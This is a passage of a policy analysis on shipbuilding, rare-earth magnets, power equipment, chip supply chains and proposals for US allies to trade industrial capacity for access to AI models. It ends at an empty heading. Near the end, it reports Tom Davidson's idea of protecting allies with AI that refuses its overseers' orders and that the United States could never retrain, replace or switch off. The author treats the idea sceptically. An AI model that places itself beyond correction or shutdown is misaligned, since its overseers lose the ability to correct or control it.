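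Shipbuilders have a rule of thumb that a job taking one hour in a workshop takes three hours in a hull block and eight aboard the launched ship. A good yard therefore does as much work as possible early, which requires a finished design and parts that arrive on time. One late engine or switchboard can delay hundreds of later jobs until after launch, when they take longest.

The time each ship spends in dock often limits a shipyard's output. A dock can launch five ships a year if each occupies it for ten weeks, but only one if each stays for a year. Software that shortens this time by planning the work better could raise output without a new dock, provided the yard has enough welders, electricians and parts. South Korean shipbuilding employed about 200,000 people in 2014 but fewer than 100,000 by 2022, and its yards now rely heavily on foreign workers. Some American naval yards have lost more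 than half of their new hires within a year.

### What robots and AI have changed

South Korean companies have published some large gains for single tasks. In 2023 Samsung Heavy Industries presented a laser robot that welds a two-metre seam in the lining of a gas tank in about one minute instead of five. Hanwha Ocean, then called Daewoo Shipbuilding, reported that a pipe-welding robot cut preparation time by about 60%.

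These gains are much smaller as a share of the labour for a whole ship. If preparing pipe welds took a hypothetical 2% of that labour, a 60% cut in preparation work would save 1.2% of the total. Figures for whole yards are mostly targets. HD Hyundai, South Korea's largest shipbuilder, wants 30% higher productivity and 30% shorter building times by 2030, and Japan's government hopes that automation, AI and robots will help raise productivity by 25%.

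Total output doesn't measure how much the robots have helped, because it depends heavily on demand. World completions in the early 2020s were well below their 2008–2011 peak, according to an OECD review of Korean shipbuilding, although the yards had better technology by then. Robots have also partly made up for a shortage of workers, which keeps output from falling but does not raise it.

### Prices and building times

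The table compares similar ships. Prices are approximate, and the destroyer times run from keel-laying to delivery or commissioning.

| | United States | South Korea or Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Container ship for 3,600 containers | $333 million | about $55 million |
| 50,000-ton tanker, first steel to delivery | more than 2 years | about 1 year |
| Large destroyer with the Aegis combat system, price | over $2.5 billion | $1 billion (South Korea), $1.5 billion (Japan) |
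| The same destroyers, building time | 44 months | 37 months (South Korea), 35 months (Japan) |

The destroyers are the American *Jack H. Lucas*, the South Korean *Jeongjo the Great* and the Japanese *Maya*, which each carry between 88 and 96 missile cells. Their prices differ much more than their build times, but neither comparison is exact. Governments count weapons and design work differently in their prices, keel-laying can come early or late in construction, and the US Navy has its own standards for surviving damage.

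A container ship built in the United States costs six times as much as one built in South Korea, a difference that lower Korean wages can't explain. South Korean yards build long runs of similar ships and have hundreds of suppliers nearby. The Philadelphia yard that is building the American ships has delivered fewer than two ships in a typical year, so the price of each ship has to cover a large share of the yard's fixed costs.

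That yard, now owned by South Korea's Hanwha, had already built tankers in the 2000s and 2010s to plans from Hyundai Mipo, a South Korean shipbuilder, and bought many of the components through it. The tankers still cost three to four times as much as Asian ones. A good design was therefore not enough to bring costs down to Asian levels, which matters for AI because models can contribute most to design.

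A poor decision about a design can also do more harm than a slow one. The US Navy based its *Constellation* frigate on a proven Italian ship, then changed so much of it that the two designs had little in common. Construction began before the new design was complete. The programme ended with two ships under construction and the price approaching that of a destroyer, as James Wirtz recounts in *Shipbuilding*, a collection from the Center for International Maritime Security. AI could have redrawn the ship faster, but the Navy would still have had to settle on a design.

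### American restrictions on foreign-built ships

Three laws limit how much the United States can use allied yards:

- The Jones Act of 1920 requires ships that carry cargo between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and American-crewed.
- Section 8679 of Title 10 of the US Code bans foreign yards from building ships for the armed forces, or any major part of a hull or superstructure.
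- Section 8680 generally bars foreign yards from overhauling Navy ships whose home port is in the United States, apart from repairs needed during a voyage.

The ban on foreign-made major hull parts prevents a compromise in which South Korean workers build large blocks and American workers assemble them. Foreign engines and pumps are generally allowed.

Presidents can waive section 8679 for national security after giving Congress 30 days' notice. President Trump waived it for up to four icebreakers in October 2025 (The White House, *Construction of Arctic Security Cutters*). The White House's *Rebuilding the United States Navy and America's Shipbuilding Industrial Base*, from August 2026, lets foreign companies build up to six ships in their home countries, the first two in each of up to three classes. The classes would come from warships for escort and anti-submarine work, tankers that refuel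 the fleet, and ships that carry vehicles.

In return, a company must build or buy an American shipyard, train American workers, license its techniques and find American suppliers. Pribyl, Noe and colleagues (2026) warn in a law firm's briefing, *President Trump Signs Memorandum for Major Navy Shipbuilding Overhaul*, that these terms may be a substantial commitment. The memorandum also stops the Navy from changing a proven design without the defense secretary's approval, which addresses the main fault of the *Constellation* programme. In *The Three Foreign Frigates Being Studied For Possible U.S. Navy Service*, Trevithick (2026) identified Japanese, South Korean and Turkish designs as candidates.

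Congress, by contrast, had already moved to limit foreign construction of Navy ships. A Senate committee's bill would remove the president's power to waive the ban (Barrett, 2026, *Congress seeks to limit US Navy vessels built in foreign shipyards*). It would let allied yards build only two ships per class, and only tankers and vehicle carriers. The House passed a bill in July that barred the use of defence money for any foreign-built Navy ship. The White House budget office objected that this would make it harder to use allied yards (Nam, 2026, *Trump order on foreign-built US ships boosts Hanwha, but strings attached*).

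Matthew Paxton, who heads the Shipbuilders Council of America, welcomes foreign investment in American yards but told WorkBoat that building ships overseas undercuts the government's plan to revive them. His members have a stake in this because they would lose the orders, but his argument has some merit. Yards need steady work to keep skilled workers. In a war with China, the big South Korean yards at Ulsan and Geoje would also be within easy reach of Chinese missiles, and American yards could keep repairing ships if allied ones closed.

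Supporters of relaxing the rules can point out that after a century of protection under the Jones Act, American yards build almost no large merchant ships, although without the act they might build none. Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy proposes a narrower change in *Let Foreign Yards Build U.S. Navy Auxiliary and Service Ships Now* (Wills 2026). He argues against starting with warships because navies build to different standards and few recent foreign designs have seen combat. Supply ships avoid most of these problems, and the fleet needs them badly. His proposal looks the most practical in the short term, since an allied yard could build a tanker much as it does for commercial customers.

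### What allied help had delivered by late 2026

Ship repair has produced the quickest results. In September 2024 Hanwha Ocean received the *Wally Schirra*, a 40,000-ton American supply ship, at its Geoje shipyard and returned it about six months later. The company's engineers found more damage than expected and rebuilt the rudder without the original drawings. HD Hyundai began similar work on another supply ship in 2025. In Japan, local workers have maintained American warships at the US Navy's Yokosuka base for decades. Repairs in Asia spare damaged ships the voyage across the Pacific and free American docks, but they don't add ships to the fleet.

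New construction depends mostly on money not yet spent. During tariff negotiations in 2025, South Korea promised $150 billion for American shipbuilding. The table lists promises and results separately.

| Stage | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pledged | $150 billion from South Korea |
| Planned | $5 billion for Hanwha's Philadelphia yard; a new yard by HD Hyundai and the American builder Kiewit |
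| Approved | A further $400 million for Philadelphia |
| Ordered from Philadelphia since the takeover | Four tankers and a Navy landing ship, among others |
| Spent by Hanwha there | About $100 million to buy the yard and $350 million on upgrades |
| Delivered from those new orders | None |

The investment figures for Philadelphia come from The Maritime Executive's *Hanwha Transitions Ownership of Philly Shipyard as It Seeks Defense Work* (2026). Hanwha's $450 million is about 0.3% of the pledge, and some of it may not count toward the pledge because Hanwha bought the shipyard beforehand. In mid-2026 South Korea's state-backed banks were still preparing to carry out the plan, according to The Maritime Executive's *South Korea Gears Up to Implement U.S. Shipbuilding Investment Plan*. The two governments opened a joint shipbuilding centre in Washington in July. The Korea Daily's *HD Hyundai*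 (2026) reported the plan for a new yard in October.

Hanwha bought the Philadelphia yard in December 2024. The yard has since delivered training ships for merchant officers and a vessel that lays rock on the seabed, all ordered from the previous owner. It cut the first steel for its four tankers on 17 November 2026 and should deliver them in 2029 and 2030 (Schuler, 2026, *Hanwha Philly Shipyard Begins Construction of First of Four Jones Act Tankers*). They will be the first American-built tankers of their size in nearly a decade. The buyer is Hanwha's own shipping company, so the order does not show that American-built tankers have become competitive.

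The yard's first Navy contract is worth $269 million and covers one landing ship, with options for three more. Nam (2026), in *Hanwha bags 1st US Navy shipbuilding order*, expects construction to start in the last quarter of 2027, almost three years after Hanwha bought the yard. The yard has never built a warship and reportedly hopes to gain full naval certification by 2028. It has lost money in each of its first six quarters under Hanwha.

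Hanwha eventually aims to build 20 ships a year at its Philadelphia yard, roughly ten times the yard's usual output. Its Geoje yard in South Korea already delivers about one a week, so the company knows how to run such an operation. It still has to find thousands of American workers and build more docks, and its suppliers have little reason to move to Philadelphia until there are enough orders. South Korean instructors can speed up training, but companies became wary of sending staff after American immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant in Georgia in September 2025.

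### Uncrewed ships

Uncrewed ships could avoid some of these limits. They need no cabins, galleys or lifeboats, and a small one doesn't need a large dock. *Defiant*, an experimental vessel developed by DARPA, is 55 metres long, weighs 240 tonnes and has no space for people. A Washington State builder of ferries and workboats made it. The United States has many more yards of that kind than yards that can build destroyers.

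Allies can also help build uncrewed ships. In 2025 HD Hyundai and Anduril announced that they would build the first of a series of uncrewed ships in South Korea and later ones in Seattle. Anduril supplies the software that steers the ship and plans its missions, while HD Hyundai designs and builds the hull. The arrangement resembles the one for Navy ships in the August memorandum, but production of small hulls is much easier to move to an American yard.

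Reliability may be a harder problem than navigation for uncrewed vessels. No engineer is aboard to clear a blocked filter, so the Navy has tested engines for 720 hours (30 days) without human help. Congress is also still setting rules for the software, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on how autonomously these vessels must be able to operate. Even if they passed every test, they would do only part of a destroyer's work, and any missiles they carried would come from the same overstretched factories.

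## Magnets, minerals, power equipment and chip-making tools

Shipyards, missile plants and robot factories mostly assemble parts that other companies make. One part can rarely replace another, so the elasticity of substitution between them is close to zero. If each unit needs aᵢ of input i and the plant can get xᵢ of it a year, yearly output is:

Q = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

A plant with the staff and machines to finish 100,000 robots a year will finish 20,000 if it gets only a fifth of the motors it needs.

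A missing part can halt production even if it is very cheap. In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packaged most of Nexperia's European-made chips. Many of these chips cost only a few cents, but Honda had to stop a car factory in Mexico because it couldn't get enough of them.

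A stock of parts lets a manufacturer keep producing while it replaces a lost supplier. If it loses a share f of its supply and needs T months to find another source, it can maintain full output with a stock equal to f × T months of normal use. If the lost source is a country that supplied 94% of a part, and replacing it takes three years, the manufacturer needs about 34 months' worth, far more than most hold.

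### One magnet, from ore to motor

China accounted for 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. The strongest type, neodymium-iron-boron, is mostly iron and about 30% rare earths by weight. Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine.

| Step | What workers do | China's share |
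|---|---|---|
| Mining | Dig and crush the ore, then concentrate the useful minerals | 60% |
| Separation | Dissolve the concentrate and split it into pure oxides | 91% |
| Metal and alloy | Turn oxide into metal with an electric current, then melt it with iron and boron | about 90% |
| Magnet | Grind the alloy to powder, press it in a magnetic field, bake it, cut it and coat it | 94% |

The share for metal and alloy is a US Department of Energy estimate for 2020, and the others are the IEA's for 2024.

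Rare earths are hard to separate because neighbouring elements are chemically almost alike. Plants mix the dissolved metals with an oily liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than the next, let the two liquids settle, and repeat. Suppose each round changes the ratio between two elements by a factor of 1.5. Starting from an even mixture, 17 rounds give a ratio of about 985 to 1 (1.5¹⁷), or 99.9% purity. A working plant has hundreds of tanks because it has to separate many elements and keep all of them pure.

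The American company MP Materials mines rare earths at Mountain Pass in California. Until April 2025 it shipped much of its concentrate to China for processing, so American rare earths could return to the United States in Chinese-made magnets.

In a robot joint, current through copper coils turns the rotor inside them, which carries magnets. A missile uses a similar motor, with gears, to swing its fins and steer. This motor is small and gets hot, and heat weakens neodymium magnets, so makers add dysprosium or terbium to them or use samarium-cobalt magnets instead. China separates nearly all the world's dysprosium and terbium.

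China made only about half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005. Its lead therefore comes mainly from two decades of building plants, and other countries could in principle build them too.

### China's export controls since 2025

In April 2025 China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including samarium, dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making most versions of the Swift in Japan from late May into June. European parts makers also shut several production lines. Chinese officials then granted more licences and exports recovered, although the IEA found that magnets made outside China still sold at a significant premium.

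The October 2025 controls went much further, adding five elements, processing equipment and foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. The figure counts all output that depends on these materials, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The shortage in spring 2025 did far less damage because it was brief and companies had some stock.

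China suspended the October controls in November 2025, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April licences remain in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). Separate restrictions apply to gallium and germanium, used in radar and other chips, and to antimony, used in ammunition. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) gives the latest terms of these restrictions.

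| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Five more rare earths, equipment, battery materials and foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (December 2024) | In force |
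| Tighter dual-use controls on Japan (January 2026) | No suspension announced |

The truce therefore helps carmakers much more than missile makers. From January 2027 American law will also stop the Pentagon from buying magnets containing rare earths mined or refined in China, with some exceptions. In 2022 the Pentagon halted F-35 deliveries for about a month after finding Chinese alloy in a magnet in one of the jet's pumps. The part was safe and the government granted a waiver, but the case showed how little prime contractors knew about their smaller suppliers.

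### How much magnet capacity the allies are building

The table gives rated capacity in tonnes of magnets a year, based on company announcements up to late 2025. New plants usually take a year or more to reach that capacity.

| Company and site | Open or starting up by end of 2025 | Planned total |
|---|---|---|
| Noveon, Texas | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| MP Materials, Texas | 1,000 | 10,000, with the main new plant due to start in 2028 |
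| VAC (Germany), South Carolina | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| USA Rare Earth, Oklahoma | none | 600 in 2026, 4,800 later |
| Vulcan Elements, North Carolina | pilot line | 10,000 over several years |
| Neo Performance Materials (Canada), Estonia | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The American sites have about 5,000 tonnes of magnet capacity open or starting up and 29,000 tonnes planned. China exported about 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024 and used much more at home. Japan's Shin-Etsu, Proterial and TDK are the main established makers outside China and have experience that the newcomers lack.

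Weapons need very few tonnes of magnets. Even if every interceptor contained 5 kg, 2,000 interceptors a year would take only 10 tonnes, which a government could easily store. Humanoid robots could need far more. Analysts commonly assume 2 to 4 kg of magnets per robot, so a million robots a year would use 2,000 to 4,000 tonnes, or 40–80% of the American magnet-making capacity that had opened by the end of 2025.

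By the IEA's count, projects outside China could supply metals, alloys and magnets containing about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths by 2035. If magnets are 30% rare earths by weight, that is enough for about 60,000 tonnes of them. But the 18,000 tonnes is only about a third of the planned mine output, so ore from new allied mines may still have to go to China for processing. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) reports that refining outside China is growing from a small base and that world investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025.

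Equipment is a bigger obstacle than money. The IEA estimates that $60 billion over ten years would meet demand outside China, which is about 7% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend, mostly on computing. Private investors hesitate because Chinese magnets are cheaper and Chinese producers could lower prices further once a new plant opens. The Pentagon dealt with this in July 2025 by guaranteeing MP Materials a minimum price for ten years. Equipment supply is harder to speed up because few companies outside China make the casting machines, electrolysis cells and presses, and delivery can take several years.

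A stockpile would be quicker. The IEA puts the net operating cost of storing one year of exposed imports at around $200 million for all countries outside China. In the example above, a year of stock would cover only about a third of the time needed to build a replacement supply, though rationing could make it last longer for weapons.

### Batteries and drone motors

China makes roughly three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells and more than nine-tenths of the graphite material in their negative electrodes. Its October 2025 controls covered some advanced batteries and graphite, and the suspension applies to these too.

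South Korean and Japanese companies are the main alternative suppliers. Partly through their investment, American plants could make more than 200 gigawatt-hours of battery cells a year by the end of 2024. A small attack drone carries perhaps 0.15 kilowatt-hours, so all 340,000 drones in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme would need about 0.05 gigawatt-hours. That is a tiny fraction of American capacity, but most of the plants make heavy cells for cars, and drones need light ones that release their energy quickly. A plant for drone cells could be small, and a company using existing designs and imported machines might open one in a year or two, though it would probably still buy Chinese graphite at first.

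The motors follow the same pattern. If a drone's four motors contain 50 g of magnets, the whole programme would need about 17 tonnes. Allied magnet makers could supply that now, but allied countries lack China's network of workshops that wind and test small motors by the million at a few dollars each.

### Gas turbines

Data centres and factories also compete for electricity. An aluminium smelter that makes 600,000 tonnes a year needs about one gigawatt, as much as a very large data centre. In the United States, many developers want gas-fired power stations because these can run at any hour and need less land than solar farms.

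A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives the hot gas through rows of blades. The gas is hotter than the blades' melting point, so makers cast each blade from a nickel alloy, often as a single crystal, with fine cooling channels inside. Only a few foundries can do this reliably, and they also supply jet engine makers.

Three companies dominate the market for large turbines. Jaffe (2026) set out their order books as of mid-2026:

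| Company | Home country | Turbines on order or reserved |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | United States | 116 GW |
| Siemens Energy | Germany | 69 GW |
| Mitsubishi | Japan | 35 GW |

German and Japanese companies hold 47% of this total. Their true share may be higher, because the American figure includes reservations for production slots and the Japanese figure counts only the largest models.

GE Vernova (2026) expected its output to reach 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At those rates, delivering the orders it already had in July would take until about the end of 2030. Growth of 50% in four years is much slower than the yearly doubling that Binder calculated for automated industry. The three makers have good reason to add capacity cautiously, because they expanded in the early 2000s for a boom that soon collapsed. High prices also make caution profitable.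 GE Vernova's average price per kilowatt in 2026 should be nearly 50% above that of 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW of gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026 and took orders for another 15 GW, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). At that pace its backlog would last almost three years even if new orders stopped. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity. South Korea's Doosan, which built its first large turbine only in 2019, will ship seven turbines totalling 2.7 GW to an American data centre, one a month from May 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility to Supply Seven Gas Turbines to U.S. Data Center*. Doosan's entry is encouraging for the allies, although a customer who ordered in March 2026 still had to wait more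 than three years.

### Large transformers

A power station also needs transformers to raise the voltage for long-distance lines, and a factory or data centre needs others to lower it. The largest weigh about 400 tons. Workers stack thin sheets of special steel into a core, wind copper around it, dry the paper insulation in an oven and seal everything in a tank of oil. Utilities order so many variations that manufacturers build only about 1.3 large transformers per design (Pereira, 2026, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*), so they gain little from repetition.

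The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would provide 80% of the US supply of power transformers in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. The average wait for a power transformer in spring 2025 was 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Prices had risen by about 77% since 2019.

The shortage has eased somewhat. Wood Mackenzie put it at about 15% of demand in 2026, half its estimate for 2025. But new American restrictions on Chinese-built equipment will make the shortage worse, mainly for data centres, since most utilities already avoided Chinese suppliers.

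South Korean companies have won the most visible orders. LS Electric has a $312 million contract to supply a data centre in the south-eastern United States. HD Hyundai Electric has a plant in Alabama, and Hyosung has one in Tennessee. Kitco's *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) reports $769 million in orders for Turkey's Astor. Hitachi Energy, a Japanese-owned company based in Switzerland, is building a large plant in Virginia that should open in 2028, and Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. Even an American-made transformer may need foreign steel, because the United States has only one producer of the type used in the core.

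### Chips: where China depends on the allies

Allied companies are far harder to replace in chip-making. The shares in the table are approximate figures for 2024 or 2025, and the times are rough estimates based on how long similar projects took.

| Input | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | 10 years or more from scratch |
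| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a chip wafer | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, Japan | about 90% | 3 to 5 years, longer for the most advanced |
| The most advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | about 90% | 4 years with TSMC's help, much longer without |
| High-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips beside an AI processor | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | about 80% | 2 to 4 years for an existing memory maker |

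An EUV machine fires a laser at some 50,000 droplets of tin a second. The droplets turn into plasma and give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct this light onto the wafer. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with the technology only in 2019. Engineers spent most of those 13 years making the light bright enough and the machine reliable.

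China started later but knows the method works. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, including former ASML staff, had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. AI and second-hand parts from older machines may help the engineers, so ten years is probably too long an estimate for China.

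Some chip-making materials are harder to replace than others. Within a few years of Japan tightening controls on exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies had greatly reduced their purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which is used for etching. They made much less progress in replacing Japanese photoresist for EUV machines, because each formula has to match a particular production process.

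TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started mass production in late 2024. This was close to the best case, because TSMC was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan. TSMC kept its newest processes in Taiwan, and in 2025 processors made in Arizona still had to be sent there for advanced packaging. Memory has been easier to diversify. The American company Micron raised its share of high-bandwidth memory from around 5% to 20% in about two years, though it makes much of that memory in Taiwan.

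Despite these strengths, the allies still depend on China. ASML's machines use rare-earth magnets to move wafers, as do many other tools in a chip plant.

### Whether AI has shortened these delays

AI has sped up the search for new materials. In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced a permanent magnet without rare earths that it had designed with AI and made in a laboratory with the University of Sheffield. The work took three months, which the company called 200 times faster than usual. It did not publish evidence that the magnet could match neodymium magnets in a motor, which a robot maker would need.

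Microsoft and the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI and simulation to narrow 32 million possible battery materials to 18 promising ones. Chemists made one that could use up to 70% less lithium and tested it in a small battery. The effort took about nine months. But the material conducted less well than leading alternatives, and it would still have to survive years of charging before a manufacturer trusted it.

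Automated laboratories could shorten the next step. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley reported using robots and AI to make 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The chemist Robert Palgrave and his colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had not made any new materials, partly because its software had misread X-ray patterns. More recent models may well avoid such errors, but making thousands of tonnes of a material in a factory is still much harder than making a correct sample of a few grams.

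The clearest result in process design comes from chip production, where TSMC uses Nvidia's cuLitho software to calculate the patterns on its masks, the templates through which a lithography machine prints a chip. Nvidia said in 2024 that 350 of its systems could do the work of 40,000 ordinary processors, and that a two-week calculation could run overnight. Most of the speedup came from faster chips and better algorithms, and AI roughly doubled the speed again. Faster calculations can bring a new chip into production sooner, but they don't increase the number of wafers the plant can print each day.

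After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japanese companies and officials worked together to use less rare-earth material by redesigning products and magnets already in production. The IEA reports that total demand fell to 30% below its 2010 level. Japan did this before modern AI, which could plausibly help other countries do the same much faster, since it can test thousands of motor designs in simulation and many would need no new material.

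AI might also supply some missing know-how. The IEA has identified gaps outside China in chemical data for separating rare earths and in practical experience of making magnets to industrial standards. Models that learn from plant data could fill part of these gaps and help a new producer avoid many failed batches. The producer would still need a plant first, and some of the machines take years to arrive.

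## What allies can offer the United States and on what terms

The United States has the strongest AI models, and its allies make many of the machines, parts and ships it would need to put those models to industrial use. Several writers have suggested a trade in which allies would commit factories and supplies to the American side of the rivalry with China in return for dependable access to the models.

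Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has developed the idea in most detail. He writes about "middle powers", meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China. On his blog, he describes AI as a force multiplier for the industry and armed forces a country already has. Allies have little chance of improving the American models, but they can greatly increase the amount of industry that the models can be applied to.

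The full exchange would work roughly as follows:

1. American companies build frontier models and run them in data centres at home and in allied countries.
2. Allied manufacturers use the models to redesign products and run their plants, and they share production data that helps the developers improve the models.
3. Allies expand output of goods the United States lacks, such as ships, transformers and robots.
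4. American buyers get an agreed share of that output, or priority in a crisis.
5. Allied firms and governments get the same models as their American counterparts, with some protection against a cut-off.

Published proposals go into much more detail about access to models than about how much the allies would have to deliver.

A simple calculation shows why the trade could suit both sides. Let strength equal a country's share of world manufacturing times a factor m, which is higher when its factories use better AI. The United States has 17.3% of world manufacturing and China 27.7%, so the United States would need an m 1.6 times China's to match it alone. With the allies' 26% added, it would need only 0.64 times China's. But this works only if allied factories have good AI too. If m were 2 in the United States and China but only 1 in allied countries, the American side would have 61 units of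 strength against China's 55. With m at 2 everywhere, it would have 87. The calculation treats all factories as interchangeable, which they are not, but it shows that Washington would weaken its own side by withholding models from the factories it was counting on.

### What Leicht and Davidson propose

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht advised governments to screen purchases of industrial firms by foreign buyers such as Prometheus, a company backed by Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. A family that owns a factory worth a few hundred million dollars today might happily sell it for a few billion, even though it could be worth far more once AI can run it well. The country would then have less to offer the United States.

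Screening out a foreign buyer may mean losing the money to expand the plant. European rules are tightening, but with China in mind. *Europe's Strategic Sectors* (Barth, Kemp and Coleman, 2026) describes a draft EU law that would put conditions on large investments from countries with more than 40% of world capacity in a sector such as batteries or solar panels. Those conditions would rarely apply to an American buyer.

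Leicht also wants governments to make plants ready for AI. Workers might try a model's suggested change to a robot's gearbox, sensors would record the result, and the model would revise its suggestion. This requires skilled workers, plenty of sensors, production lines that staff can rearrange quickly, and data laws that let the results reach an American developer. Without these, an AI company may find it easier to build a new plant in the United States. Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies.

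Leicht's main proposal is that allies trade computing capacity for access to AI models. An ally would offer a site and power for a large data centre, and the AI company would promise in writing to sell that country the same models it sells in the United States. He thinks a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be an attractive offer, since a big data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months. He would rather allies sign with companies than with the US government, which tends to link technology to unrelated disputes. For example, a technology deal between the United States and Britain stalled after American negotiators brought food standards into it in December 2025. Companies with billions of dollars invested abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions.

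Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, argues in a post for Forethought that the United States needs its allies because it is unclear whether it or China will develop superintelligence first or win the industrial expansion that follows. He says the allies should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

Davidson thinks access alone might keep allies prosperous, because much of the gain from AI could go to factory owners, as in Forethought's example of German robot makers. But the gain would go to Americans if one developer had a far better model than the rest, or if American investors had already bought the factories.

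The table compares the protections that the two men suggest.

| Risk to the ally | Leicht | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Developers raise prices or offer worse service | Software that can switch between models | Competition between AI companies |
| Scarce computing goes to American customers | Data centres at home and contracts with suppliers in several countries | Data centres at home and large shareholdings in AI companies |
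| Washington cuts off access | Secure national sites for critical uses, with a weaker allied model in reserve | A credible option of turning to China |
| The United States no longer needs allies | Control of factories that AI still depends on | Means of destroying US data centres, and AI that refuses to help crush other countries |

Leicht accepts that no contract removes the risk of a complete cut-off. If a company breaks its promise, the host country can switch off the power to the company's data centre, and it loses its investment. That is a strong penalty for a company but a much weaker one for a government acting on national security grounds.

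Davidson's last two protections would be very hard to obtain. He presents the ability to destroy data centres as a measure for later, when governments fully understand what superintelligence could do. An AI that refused to help attack allies would protect them only if the United States could never retrain it, replace it or switch it off. He admits that such a permanent transfer of power to AI might "seem insane" to Americans and that outsiders would struggle to verify it.

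### Brookings on industrial AI and Rhodium on scale

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that the allies' best opportunity is in physical and industrial AI. American companies dominate general-purpose AI services but are less established in robotics and factories. China is already strong there, so Brookings advises allies not to compete on price or volume. It recommends that they concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports, telecoms and defence, where buyers care about who controls a system and which country's laws apply to it.

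It is sensible for allied companies to specialize in trusted products, such as control systems for ports, and leave the mass market to China. These products are valuable to the United States, but the strategy will not produce the huge numbers of motors, robots and drones that an industrial expansion or a long war would need.

Brookings' main example is Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI models for robots and industry, with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Rival manufacturers could train a shared model at each plant and pool only the changes to it, so they wouldn't have to hand over their data. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export law. It doesn't expect its main robotics model until around 2030.

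Government purchasing may build a market faster than subsidies. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, while the EU and its members are offering up to €10 billion for new AI data centres. If public bodies committed 1% of one year's purchases to trusted industrial AI, suppliers would have €20 billion of orders, which they could borrow against to build new plants. Brookings proposes opening these contracts to Japanese and South Korean suppliers in exchange for equal treatment of European suppliers.

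Rhodium Group argues that the United States can't match China's scale on its own, because scale depends on customers as well as factories. A large home market lets a company spread the cost of research and equipment over more units, and China is increasingly reserving its own market for Chinese suppliers. Rhodium therefore wants the United States and its partners to pool their demand, so that their companies can grow without Chinese customers.

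Rhodium scores each side from 0 to 4, based mainly on market share. Its "G7+" covers the G7, the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials, including magnets and batteries | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud computing | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
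| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Phones, computers, drones and robots | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

Partners help the United States enormously in chips and usefully in energy, but add almost nothing in raw materials. In devices, the United States and its partners together still score less than half as high as China. China leads in AI models partly because its cheap open-weight models are widely used, and the score counts adoption as well as quality.

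Even in Rhodium's optimistic scenario for 2035, the coalition trails China by 1.3 to 2.5 in raw materials and 1.7 to 1.9 in devices. Getting that far would take joint tariffs on Chinese goods, shared security rules and an agreement to retaliate together if China restricted exports. Rhodium makes a good case that a coalition is necessary, but judging by its own numbers, it would probably not be enough to overtake China in hardware within a decade.

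### How much allied capacity would be available

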